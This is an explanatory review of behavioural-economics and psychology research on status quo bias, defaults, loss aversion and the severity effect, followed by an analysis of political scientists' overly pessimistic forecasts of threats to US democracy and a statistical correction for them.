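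For the car, people in the first sample did not reliably choose any colour more often when it was the existing one. In the second sample, they did so for red and tan, but they chose silver blue less often when it was the existing colour. The original students had shown a strong bias on this question, as 53% chose red when it was the existing colour and 15% chose it when another colour was. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour costs nothing and that most people know which colours they like, while a new job or budget brings costs and uncertainties that readers can imagine even if the question doesn't mention them. Their experiments could not test this explanation. They also estimate that the 1988 samples gave only a 57% chance, on average, of detecting effects of the size originally reported, so the original figures for single options deserve little weight.

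### Costs and missing information

If people stay with their current option because switching is expensive or the alternatives are unfamiliar, the bias should disappear when switching is free and people know all the options equally well. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out switching costs in the inheritance question and still found a bias. Unfamiliarity may still explain part of it, because the bias faded in the replication of the car question, where participants had the least to imagine.

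Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, asked 143 students at New York University to choose between pairs of gambles, then gave each student one gamble to own and offered the same choices again as swaps. Some gambles used a bag with 50 white and 50 black chips, and others used a bag whose mixture nobody knew. When the students knew the odds of both gambles, or of neither, owning one made no reliable difference to their choices. When they knew the odds of only one, owning a gamble made them 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose it.

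An explanation based on information doesn't easily account for that pattern, because students also stuck to a gamble with unknown odds when they could have had one with known odds. Neither does loss aversion, which predicts a bias in all four combinations. Maltz and Romagnoli suspect that the bias depends on how different the options are from each other. The effect was also small. Already having a gamble raised the average payoff students needed from an alternative by 5% or 6%.

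### Loss aversion and the coffee mugs

Loss aversion predicts that people will want more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested it in a market with 44 students at Cornell University. In the first three rounds, the students traded tokens. Each student learned how much money the experimenters would pay them for a token, and half of the students received one. Since the experimenters handed out the tokens without regard to value, about 11 of the 22 tokens should have changed hands in each round. The three rounds produced 12, 11 and 10 sales.

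Then the experimenters gave mugs, which cost $6 at the university bookstore, to every other student and ran the market again under the same rules. The prediction was again 11 sales, but the four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The tokens had traded freely, so the cost of trading, confusion about the rules and a habit of haggling cannot explain the difference. The students did not trade more as the rounds went on. Over four such experiments, sales reached 91% of the predicted number for tokens and 31% for mugs, pens and other goods.

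In the Simon Fraser University experiment, sellers wanted more than twice the choosers' $3.12 for a mug. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports a median price of $2.87 for a third group, who could buy a mug with their own money. Buyers and choosers valued the mug almost equally, so the sellers' higher price came from their reluctance to give it up. Another experiment in the paper suggests that owning a thing does not make it more appealing. After half of a class received pens, 56% of the owners preferred a pen to two chocolate bars, compared with 24% of the others, but the owners did not rate pens as more attractive.

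Critics accept most of these results but explain them differently. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, blame the experimental procedure. An experimenter who hands somebody a mug may seem to be recommending it, or giving a present that it would be rude to swap. When Plott and Zeiler removed such cues, people no longer favoured the object they had received, and when they restored the usual procedure, the preference returned. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that people who leave things alone unless they have a clear reason to act would keep their mugs and refuse bets whatever their λ. The mug experiments show that ownership can change the price people ask, but they don't show that loss aversion is the cause.

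### Regret

People may also stay with what they have because they expect to blame themselves if a change turns out badly. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's example is a parent who would never leave a sleeping baby alone for a 15-minute errand but would happily take it along in the car, although the car is arguably about ten times as dangerous. A fire at home would bring terrible guilt, and a road accident would bring much less. (Leaving a baby alone is, of course, also a breach of what other people expect, so the example mixes regret with social norms.)

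In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) asked 62 students to compare two investors with the same final profit or loss. One had switched shares, and the other had considered switching but done nothing. When both had ended up with the worse of two possible results, 68% of the students thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. When both had ended up with the better result, slightly more than half thought the one who had switched would feel better, though that majority could be due to chance. Action seems to magnify regret, and perhaps satisfaction too. If it magnifies both, regret favours keeping the current option only when people give it more weight than satisfaction, which is a form of negativity bias.

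Regret cannot fully explain why people stay with the option they already have. Someone who keeps their old shares can look up how the other shares performed, but nobody learns how many lives a different road-safety budget would have saved. Regret should therefore be stronger for the shares. But in the replication, the bias was strongest for the budget and, of the three questions whose results replicated, weakest for the investments.

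### Doing nothing

Ritov and Baron used several choices to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the status quo. In one, 50 people saw several versions of a choice between insurance policies. In some versions, the existing policy would continue unless the subject acted. In others, it was about to change, and the subject had to object to keep it.

They then looked at cases where a person chose differently between versions. When the versions differed only in which option required action, 72% of these differences favoured the option that would result from inaction. When they differed only in which option already existed, the figure was 51%, no better than chance. But when both options required action, 62% of the differences favoured the existing one, so people also had some preference for the status quo itself. Participants had to press the space bar even to "do nothing",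 so the experiment tested whether people prefer options described as inaction when choosing them saves no effort.

Maurice Schweitzer separated the two tendencies in 1994 and found both. As Baron and Ritov report, Schweitzer's subjects preferred inaction when neither option was the status quo, and they preferred the status quo when neither option allowed inaction. Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiments also found a preference for the status quo that did not depend on omission bias. What most experiments measure as status-quo bias is therefore probably a mixture of the two, and anything that only forces people to act will remove only part of it. (Parents deciding about vaccines show omission bias with much more at stake.)

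### Defaults

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Employers and governments can choose defaults to make use of people's inertia. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania set opposite defaults for car insurance. New Jersey drivers got a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid for the full right, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they opted for the cheaper policy. About 20% of drivers in New Jersey bought the full right, and about 75% in Pennsylvania kept it. The states' drivers might have differed in other ways, but when researchers presented the two plans to groups of experimental subjects, 23% chose the full right when the limited right was the default, and 53% did when the full right was the default.

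The best-known default is automatic enrolment in a pension. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described a large American company that began to enrol new employees unless they refused. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before. Many of the new employees also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default low-risk fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. The default therefore brought in people who would have saved nothing, and probably led some others to save less than they would have chosen to.

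Later evidence suggests that automatic enrolment raises saving by less than it first appeared. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by James Choi, David Laibson and their colleagues, followed nine company plans and accounted for employees who change jobs, often before the employer's contributions fully belong to them, and for the many who withdraw their savings when they leave. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6% of income. Raising the contribution rate automatically each year added only about 0.3%, partly because many employees opted out of the increases. A default can thus have a much larger effect on the first decision than on the eventual outcome. The same may be true of organ donation, where defaults clearly raise the number of people who consent but the evidence on actual donations is mixed.

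In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and estimated an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large, though the effect varied a great deal between studies. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated an average of 0.43 standard deviations for nudges of all kinds, meaning changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that journals had published successes selectively, and that correcting for this reduced the average to about 0.04.

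That correction covers nudges in general and may not apply to defaults, as the psychologist Laurens van Gestel pointed out in the peer reviews that accompany *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect on decision-making*, which Chambers published in 2023. The only published test for publication bias in studies of defaults that van Gestel knew of was Jachimowicz and colleagues' own, which suggested that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. Van Gestel would still not be surprised to find some publication bias. It seems safe to say that defaults change choices, but less safe to rely on the figure of 0.68.

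### Requiring a choice

The alternative to setting a default is to make everyone choose. Ritov and Baron recommended this in 1992, because people cannot favour inaction when every option requires an action. It also avoids the main drawback of a default, which is that one option has to suit everybody.

Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied an American company that had required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. When the company moved to a telephone system, it dropped the requirement, and employees who did nothing stayed out. Three months after starting work, 69% of those who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those who didn't have to. The second group took about 30 months to reach the same level of saving. The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, but it made the change for administrative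 reasons, so the two groups were probably alike.

In an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. On those figures, the opt-in default kept many willing people from agreeing to donate, and asking people directly produced almost as many donors as presuming consent.

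Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth studied real decisions about registering as an organ donor and found no benefit from requiring people to choose. When California replaced an opt-in question with one that required a yes or no, registrations fell. In their own experiment, which also recorded real registrations, the required choice brought no increase. People were also less willing to donate the organs of somebody who had answered no than of somebody who had never signed up, so a required question can reduce donations even if registrations hold steady.

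## Whether bad outcomes are judged more probable because they are bad

Loss aversion and inertia can make people refuse a technology even when they have judged its risks correctly. The severity effect, judging an outcome more probable because it is worse, would make them misjudge the risks. In the worked example, a person with no loss aversion refused the less dangerous technology because they estimated its 2% risk at 4%. The severity effect is one possible cause of such a mistake.

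People's estimates of real dangers are a poor test of whether severity raises judged probability, because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones and people tend to overestimate rare events of every kind. Radiographers in one set of data overrated the probability that an unexplained mass was a malignant tumour. But malignant tumours are fairly rare, as Harris (2009) points out in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, so rarity could explain the error as well as severity could. A clean test needs an event whose true probability is visible and whose severity the experimenter can change. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) used an imaginary orchard for such a test.

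### An orchard with poisoned apples

The first experiment had 100 online participants. Each saw a picture of 2,236 small cells, too many to count in a reasonable time, with grey and yellow cells mixed at random. They read that each cell represented an apple tree. Grey trees had delicious apples and yellow trees had bad ones. In the severe story, a pesticide had made the bad apples fatally poisonous, and the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit in the orchard despite warnings. In the neutral story, the bad apples were merely sour. Participants estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple if she picked one at random, which equals the share of yellow cells. That share was under 5% in one picture, 50% in another and over 90% in a third.

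After exclusions, mainly for careless or suspicious answers, 73 people remained. Those who read about poison gave higher estimates for all three pictures, and the published test statistics imply an average difference of about 5 percentage points. An exact repeat and a version with new colours and proportions each produced a difference of about 3 points. Even people who read the neutral story estimated a chance at about 13% when it was under 5%, so severity was not the main source of error. A difference of 3 points is minor when the true chance is 50%, but it would raise the estimate of a 2% risk to 5%. The experiments do not show whether the effect is still that large for such small risks.

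The effect disappeared when Harris changed the story. A bomber short of fuel had to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle that contained a river and dry land, and the bomb would explode only on land. Some participants read that the land was a crowded city, and others that it was empty fields. In two experiments, with 61 and 110 people after exclusions, both groups gave nearly the same probability estimates. Harris suspected that the results differed because the farmer could still keep the daughter out of the orchard, while nobody could do anything more about the bomb.

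The next experiment tested this with the poisoned apples alone. Some of the 192 participants read that the farmer had no way left to protect the daughter. The others read that the farmer was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her, and wanted the estimate to help decide. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, though they were not higher for the picture that was almost all yellow.

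In the last experiment, 205 people estimated where debris from air force training flights would land. Severity raised their estimates when the air force could still choose another site, but not when it had no alternative. This evidence is weaker because the effect of severity did not differ reliably between the two conditions in the overall test. Only the comparisons planned in advance supported the prediction.

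### Why a careful person might estimate too high

Harris's explanation, which resembles the smoke detector principle, is that people raise their estimate of a danger when missing it would be worse than a false alarm. Someone who underestimates the chance of catching meningitis from a colleague may seek treatment too late, while overestimating it leads to some worry and a visit to the doctor. With a common cold, the two errors are about equally bad.

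Suppose a participant thinks the true share in the half-yellow picture is equally likely to be 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60%. If each point of error is equally bad in either direction, the best answer is 50%. If each point of underestimation is three times as bad as a point of overestimation, because a complacent farmer may leave the gate open, the best answer is 55%.

| Estimate given | Average cost if both errors cost 1 per point | Average cost if underestimating costs 3 per point |
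|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 12 |
| 55% | 7 | 9 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 |

If each point of underestimation causes a loss of *a* and each point of overestimation a loss of *b*, the best answer is the lowest figure that the true value has a chance of at most *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of exceeding. Here that chance is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%. The true share has a 40% chance of exceeding 50% but only a 20% chance of exceeding 55%, so the best answer is 55%. Someone certain that the share was 50% would say so whatever the losses, and someone twice as unsure, with a range from 30% to 70%, should say 60%. When no decision depends on the estimate, as with the bomb, neither error causes a loss and there is no reason to adjust the estimate.

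Whether shading helps depends on who uses the estimate. If the farmer would otherwise underrate the danger, a high figure may save the child. But if the farmer already gives a death its full weight, the high figure counts the severity twice, which in the worked example could lead people to refuse the less dangerous technology. (Political scientists who overestimate threats to democracy may be shading in this way too.)

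The account also leaves open whether people change their beliefs or only what they report. Harris thinks the belief itself probably shifts without people noticing, but the evidence is indirect. In a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, buyers and sellers of a used truck privately wrote down their estimates of the other side's limit. The estimates were biased in their own favour, although the opponent would never see them. When both sides disclosed their true limits at the end, some participants kept to their estimates and decided the opponent was lying.

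### Forecasters, patients and a rival explanation

Professionals can show the severity effect too. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) told weather forecasters in Southeast Asia the numerical chance of an impact, such as flood damage, and asked them to place a warning on a grid with separate axes for severity and likelihood. The forecasters could therefore convey how bad the impact would be without raising the likelihood. Across two studies with 363 participants, they still tended to choose a higher likelihood category for severe impacts.

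The effect varied by country and between studies. In the first study it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, and in the second it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. Rarity may also explain some of the effect, since a 40% chance is high for a disaster but ordinary for a shower. But when the same forecasters turned warnings back into percentages, they again tended to give higher figures for severe impacts. The perceived likelihood of a danger could therefore be raised twice, once when the forecaster chooses the category and again when the listener interprets it. When Liefgreen and colleagues showed forecasters the two ways of warning side by side, only 17% to 32% in each country preferred the one that raised the likelihood.

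Telling people the odds seems to only partly reduce their tendency to judge bad outcomes more probable. Hayakawa and Marian (2022), in *Communicating risk*, gave 80 people medical scenarios about preventative treatment. Each participant learned either the chance of harm from refusing the treatment or the chance of harm from accepting it, and then judged both. People thought outcomes more likely when they found them more unpleasant, even if they had just read the true figure. This tendency increased with age, but less so when people knew the relevant odds. Because participants rated the unpleasantness themselves, thinking a harm likely might also have made it seem worse. Hayakawa and Marian favour the explanation that people judge risk by how an outcome makes them feel, an idea that also appears in accounts of why people dread nuclear power.

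Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, proposed a related cause. Having a stake in an outcome arouses people, and they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. If so, both hoped-for and feared events should seem more probable than neutral ones. Vosgerau found support in four studies, including one with soccer fans. But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Harris's four experiments with good outcomes found no effect either. The bomber story also fits the arousal account poorly, because the destruction of a city should be upsetting whether or not anyone can prevent it.

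### Optimism about one's own life

The severity effect seems to conflict with a well-known psychological finding, that people are too optimistic about their own futures. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. The average student must have an average chance, so the group appeared to be mistaken. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot popularised the broader claim, summarised in the reference entry *Optimism bias*, that people overestimate the probability of good events in their own future and underestimate that of bad ones.

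Harris and Hahn (2011), in a critique also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all could produce Weinstein's result. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Suppose everyone knows their own future and answers on the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get cancer choose +3. The other 94% have a risk of zero, slightly below the average of 6%, so they choose −1. The mean answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism. For the mean to be zero, the 6% would have to choose a number above 15, but the scale stops at 3.

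Small samples make this worse, because they tend to include too few of the rare unlucky people. With 5 future patients in a sample of 100, the mean falls to −0.80. The third problem is that people overestimate how common rare diseases are. Suppose they think 20% of people will get a disease when the real rate is 6%, and that a clue, such as family history, is four times as common among future patients (80%) as among others (20%). People with the clue should raise their own estimate to 50%, and people without it should lower theirs to about 6%. Only 24% of people have the clue, fewer than if the rate were really 20%, so the average estimate of one's own risk is about 16%. This is below the 20% they give for the average person, so as a group they look optimistic, although everyone has reasoned correctly from an exaggerated rate and is far too pessimistic about the disease.

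If these flaws produce the optimism, it should depend on how rare an event is, not on whether it is good. People should look pessimistic about rare good events, such as winning an award, and about common bad ones. Kruger and Burrus had already found this pattern in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*. Their explanation is different but also doesn't involve wishful thinking. They suggested that people think about their own chances and forget that the same facts apply to everyone else.

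Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, including Weinstein, replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) that the criticisms mainly concern one kind of optimism, in which a whole group compares itself with the average, and that even for that kind they are less damaging than they look. Researchers can also compare people's forecasts with what happens to them, which avoids the scale.

### Five studies that looked for optimism

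Harris and colleagues first repeated Weinstein's method with 102 women at Cardiff University, but included more good events that were rare. The students rated their chances of bad events as below average (a mean of −0.32 on a scale from −5 to +5), as Weinstein's students had. They also rated their chances of good events as below average (−0.46), which an optimist would not do. How common the students thought an event was explained 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and how much they wanted it to happen explained nothing further.

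The other four studies did not use the comparison scale. In one, participants saw a picture of hospital beds, some contaminated with an often fatal virus. Half estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for a fellow student called Sarah. Estimates for Sarah were no higher. The next two studies also found no optimism, and in both, people gave higher probabilities to bad outcomes than to neutral ones.

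The clearest figures come from a game in which a player drew four times, with replacement, from a bag of six counters, one of them red. People told that drawing a red counter would cost the player £5 put the chance of drawing at least one at 45.7% on average, while people told of no penalty put it at 37.2%. The true chance is 52%, so the first group's average was more accurate. The difference between the two estimates is a severity effect, which does not by itself show which estimate is closer to the truth.

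The fifth study repeated the game with a stronger assurance that the £5 belonged to the participant, and there was no general severity effect. Participants who could lose their own money were pessimistic, giving higher estimates than those who judged somebody else's loss. The game is also hard to reconcile with the 2009 explanation, because players could do nothing to change their chance of a red counter, so unequal consequences of error should not have raised anyone's estimate. The severity effect therefore looks real in some settings, but it is small and irregular, and no single explanation covers all the results.

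### Wishful thinking and public projects

Wishful thinking, judging an outcome more probable because one wants it, is also hard to produce when people can see the evidence. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu collected about 1,300 probability judgements, and people rated a good outcome as more probable than a neutral one in only 30% of them.

Wishful thinking is easier to find outside the laboratory. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that fans were much more likely than neutral people to predict a win for their favourite team, even when accuracy earned large rewards. Economists have also found wishful thinking about harms, in experiments where one pattern on a screen signalled a possible electric shock. People were worse at recognising that pattern than a harmless one, particularly when the two were hard to tell apart. People may be more prone to wishful thinking when the evidence is ambiguous,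 as it usually is for new technologies.

Governments worry about optimism more than pessimism when they plan large projects. The UK Treasury's Green Book, a guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to correct for "optimism bias" by raising estimates of cost and time. The correction is based on a 2002 review of past projects by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. For an unusual civil engineering project, officials start by adding up to 66% to the capital cost, so a £100 million estimate can become £166 million. They reduce this addition as they show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. This recalibration works whether planners are sincerely hopeful or deliberately understate costs to get approval. With a new technology, developers can be too hopeful about cost while the public is too fearful of accidents.

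### How bad news could raise estimates

Bad outcomes might also seem more probable because people hear more about them. In 2019 Stuart Soroka and colleagues showed BBC news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries while measuring their heart rate and their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. On average, negative stories produced stronger reactions than positive ones, which gives editors who want attention a reason to choose bad news. But individuals differed a great deal, and some viewers would respond just as well to good news.

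A 2023 study by Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed trials that the website Upworthy had run to choose its headlines. The site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The 22,743 trials covered about 105,000 versions of stories, more than 370 million views and about 5.7 million clicks. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3% relative to a rate of about 1.5%, which is fewer than 4 extra clicks per 10,000 views. Positive words lowered the click rate. Words expressing sadness increased clicks and words expressing fear reduced them, which does not fit the idea that frightening headlines attract the most clicks.

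Neither study asked anyone for a probability, and a racing heart or a click does not show that a person thinks the event is likely. A reader may be interested in a plane crash because crashes are rare. For bad news to distort forecasts, people would also have to mistake how often they hear of an event for how often it happens. There is some evidence that they do. People overestimate how common accidents and fires are, and psychologists usually attribute this to media coverage. *Behavior in motivational conflicts is determined by magnitude of potential outcomes* describes a computer game whose players won more coins than they lost but overestimated both how often and how much they had lost. News coverage could not have caused those errors.

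The most direct evidence comes from a 1983 study in which Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of one person's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. They gave higher estimates than people who had not read the account, and the increase was about as large for unrelated causes as for the one in the story.

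## Political scientists' forecasts of threats to American democracy

American political scientists have overestimated the probability of threats to their country's democracy by more than 20 percentage points on average. It is not clear that their estimates were too high because the events were bad, since in laboratory experiments severity usually raised people's estimates by only a few points. The forecasts come from surveys of the profession that Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has run since 2017, typically with 500 to 1,000 replies. Some of the surveys asked for the probability of specific events, such as a dispute over election results leading to violence that killed more than ten people.

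### The record from 2020 to 2024

In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, the political scientist Andrew Little and Bright Line Watch scored the forecasts after the 2024 election. Little classed 73 of the 82 events in the surveys as clearly bad for democracy, and 69 of those could be scored as having happened or not. The average event had 254 forecasts. Experts gave the 69 events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% happened, an overestimate of 23 percentage points. In the October 2024 survey, the overestimate was 33 points (44% against 11%).

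The individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.22 that a no-change forecast, which gives every event 0%, would have scored. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts expected more change than occurred, whereas status-quo bias would have led them to expect too little.

The experts' errors were small for events they considered very unlikely. When they gave an event less than a 10% chance, their average forecast was 5%, and 3% of those events happened. But fewer than a quarter of the events they gave a 40% to 50% chance happened, and only 61% of those they gave more than a 90% chance did. The median forecast for each event was better than individual forecasts at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

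| Median forecast | Number of events | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | about 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

(The middle row follows from the other two and the overall 22%.) As a group, the experts were good at identifying the most probable events, but they were badly wrong about events they considered a little more likely than not, almost none of which happened.

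The October 2024 result may exaggerate the error. Two of the three events that forecasters rated above 75% but that didn't happen came from 2024. One was that Trump would attack the shift towards Democrats as postal votes came in, and the other was that he would encourage violence or intimidation during voting or counting. Trump won, so he had little reason to attack the count. Suppose a forecaster gives Trump a 50% chance of losing, and thinks that each of ten abuses has an 80% chance after a loss and no chance after a win. The right forecast for each abuse is 40%. If Trump wins, none happens and the forecasts look 40 points too pessimistic, but if he loses, about eight happen and the same forecasts look 40 points too optimistic. Little acknowledges that linked outcomes make an ordinary significance test difficult, but doubts that chance explains an error so large and so consistent across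 surveys.

### Which experts erred most

Specialists in American politics made the smallest errors, but even they overestimated the probability of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Experts from outside political science or its main subfields were the most pessimistic, and their Brier scores were only slightly better than 0.25. The quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest did about as badly. Experts who had completed only one or two surveys were more pessimistic than those who had completed ten or more. Practice may have helped, but those who kept answering surveys may also have been more careful from the start.

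The link between low ratings and gloomy forecasts is relevant to an older dispute over how much democracy has declined around the world. In 2023 Little and Anne Meng argued that the apparent decline might partly come from experts growing more pessimistic, since widely used measures of democracy rely on experts' judgement. The forecasts support part of this argument by showing that experts can be too pessimistic about a prominent country, but they can't show whether the pessimism has grown, because the questions changed from survey to survey.

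### Whether negativity bias is the cause

Only nine of the 82 events were neutral, and Little left them out as too few to analyse. That makes it hard to attribute the overestimates to negativity bias. If nearly every question concerns a bad event, experts who overestimate the chance of bad events give the same answers as experts who overestimate the chance of any event a survey asks about, or who expect too much change of every kind.

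Experts may overestimate the chance of unlikely events in general, not only bad ones. In Harris's orchard experiments, people overestimated a small chance even when the outcome was neutral, and buyers in prediction markets tend to favour "Yes". An expert with no information may also answer 50%, which is too high for any rare event. A survey would need other kinds of question to distinguish this tendency from negativity bias.

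| Question | If experts overestimate bad events | If they overestimate whatever they are asked about | If they overestimate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the president defy a court order? | too high | too high | too high |
| Will Congress pass a law against gerrymandering? | not too high | too high | too high |
| Will an unfair electoral map stay in force? | too high | too high | too low |

The choice of questions also affects the size of the error. Surveys ask about events that somebody already fears and leave out thousands that nobody expects. Suppose Bright Line Watch had added 69 far-fetched events, and experts had given them a 5% chance when 3% of them happened. Average pessimism would have fallen from 23 points to about 12, even though the experts were no better at forecasting. But the experts still bear some of the blame, because they could see the questions and should have allowed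 for how rarely such events happen.

### Political leaning and the experts' defence

Experts who dislike a president may expect too much misconduct from that president. Bright Line Watch doesn't ask its experts which party they support, but Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) accept in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* that the sample probably leans Democratic. Across 30 democratic principles, such as fraud-free elections, the experts' assessments correlate at about 0.80 with those of Democrats in the general public, and much less with those of Republicans. Only one event with a median forecast below 50% happened, the indictment of Hunter Biden, a Democratic president's son. This is consistent with partisan bias, but it is only one event, and a proper test would compare forecasts about many misdeeds by each party.

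In a reply to Little and Meng, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, most of whom belong to Bright Line Watch, found that experts who answered many surveys rated American democracy no lower than those who answered few. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 65 among experts who did not use Twitter, 68 among those who used it without often posting about democracy, and 66 among those who posted about democracy every week. V-Dem, which produces one of the main measures of democracy, had invited some of the experts to rate countries, and those experts were slightly more positive than the rest about 12 of 13 countries. Experts as a whole rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did.

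These comparisons are good evidence that the most vocal or most involved experts don't distort the results. They can't show that experts are right, because the whole profession may be too gloomy and the public gloomier still, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge. Only events can test whether the experts are right, and the events Little scored turned out contrary to the experts' forecasts, except where the median forecast was very high.

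The experts could also defend their forecasts as warnings, with the probabilities raised in the way Harris describes for dangers that people can still prevent. Some warnings may have helped to prevent the event. But if a forecast were raised because the event would be harmful, readers who already give that harm its full weight would count it twice.

### Correcting forecasts for pessimism

To recalibrate the experts' forecasts, Little first took the median forecast for each event, which cancels some of the individual errors. Little then fitted a curve relating the medians for past events to whether those events happened, and used it to convert each new median into a recalibrated forecast.

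Subtracting 23 points from every forecast would be simpler, but it would turn 90% into 67%, although the events with medians above 75% happened about 81% of the time. Little therefore let the size of the correction vary. If m is the median, the corrected probability p is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f(m))),

where f is a smooth curve that the past events determine. The formula keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever value f takes. Experts gave a 50% chance that somebody would remove the Senate parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules, by June 2025. The corrected figure was 14%, which corresponds to an f of about −1.8. They gave a 70% chance that Trump would create a board to review generals and recommend removing them, and the correction lowered it to 41%, an f of about −0.36. Forecasts that were already very high hardly changed.

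| Brier score | As the experts gave them | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median forecasts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Little calculated the impressive score of 0.10 on the same 69 events used to fit the curve, and describes no test on other events. A flexible curve can fit chance patterns in the data, particularly when only about 15 of the events happened. A stricter test would fit the curve to all but one of the surveys, score the forecasts in the one left out, and repeat this for each survey. With this test, the gain for October 2024 would probably have been smaller, because forecasts in the other surveys were less pessimistic on average and a curve fitted to them would not have lowered the October forecasts enough.

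### The correction on new questions

Bright Line Watch soon applied the curve to new events. In its *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025), 520 political scientists forecast 15 political events, and so did users of Metaculus, a website that awards prizes for accurate forecasts. The political scientists' median forecasts were often far higher than the Metaculus users'.

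| Event | Experts | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department investigates or prosecutes a leading Democrat in 2025 | 67% | 40% |
| Trump invokes the Insurrection Act in 2025 | 51% | 20% |
| A chamber of Congress votes to exempt an agency from the freedom of information law in 2025 | 50% | 15% |
| Trump uses constitutional powers to adjourn Congress in 2025 | 40% | 8% |

More than 90% of the experts regarded each of these events as a threat to democracy, so a severity effect could explain the gap between their forecasts and those of the Metaculus users. But the Metaculus users could also win prizes and had more practice at forecasting, which may have contributed to the gap.

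After the correction, the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.66 with Metaculus's. Bright Line Watch calls this a very close correspondence, which seems generous, and agreement with other forecasters is a weaker test than agreement with what happened. The largest remaining gaps concerned the Senate's confirmation of Kash Patel as FBI director and a bill to tighten voting rules. The corrected forecasts were lower than Metaculus's for both, but the Senate confirmed Patel shortly after the survey, and the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring proof of citizenship from people registering to vote. The correction did better on two other events, since Trump neither invoked the Insurrection Act nor adjourned Congress in 2025.

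Nobody seems to have published an overall score for the November 2024 forecasts that the correction lowered. The parliamentarian kept the job past the deadline, so the correction reduced the squared error for that event from 0.25 to 0.02. A single event is weak evidence about the curve's accuracy, and the 14% forecast could easily have been lucky.

### Events in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Metaculus (2025) announced a $10,000 prize pool for the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, a set of 39 questions it had built with Bright Line Watch. Each question asks whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events it was then tracking for 2025–2026 had already happened, four of them before the index opened. More than four months remained, and most questions could not settle as "No" until the period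 ended, so the final count could be higher.

Metaculus confirmed seven events after the launch, and five of them were the ones its forecasters had considered most probable. The forecasters had given a 13% probability to a company receiving a government contract worth over $100 million after donating $1 million to a group linked to Trump, and 7% to a recently retired admiral running for Congress. Both events had already happened when the human forecasters gave those figures, so their error was missing news rather than being too optimistic about the future. Two AI forecasting systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, found the relevant facts, and Metaculus then settled the questions.

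The AI systems' forecasts also show how much can depend on a question's wording. The systems put the probability of an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent in 2025–2026 at 84% and 89%, on the grounds that existing evidence nearly or fully met the criteria. Metaculus forecasters put it at 45%, and Bright Line Watch didn't consider the evidence sufficient to settle the question. If experts have a broad kind of event in mind but the scorer applies narrow criteria, the experts will look pessimistic even when their view of politics is sound.

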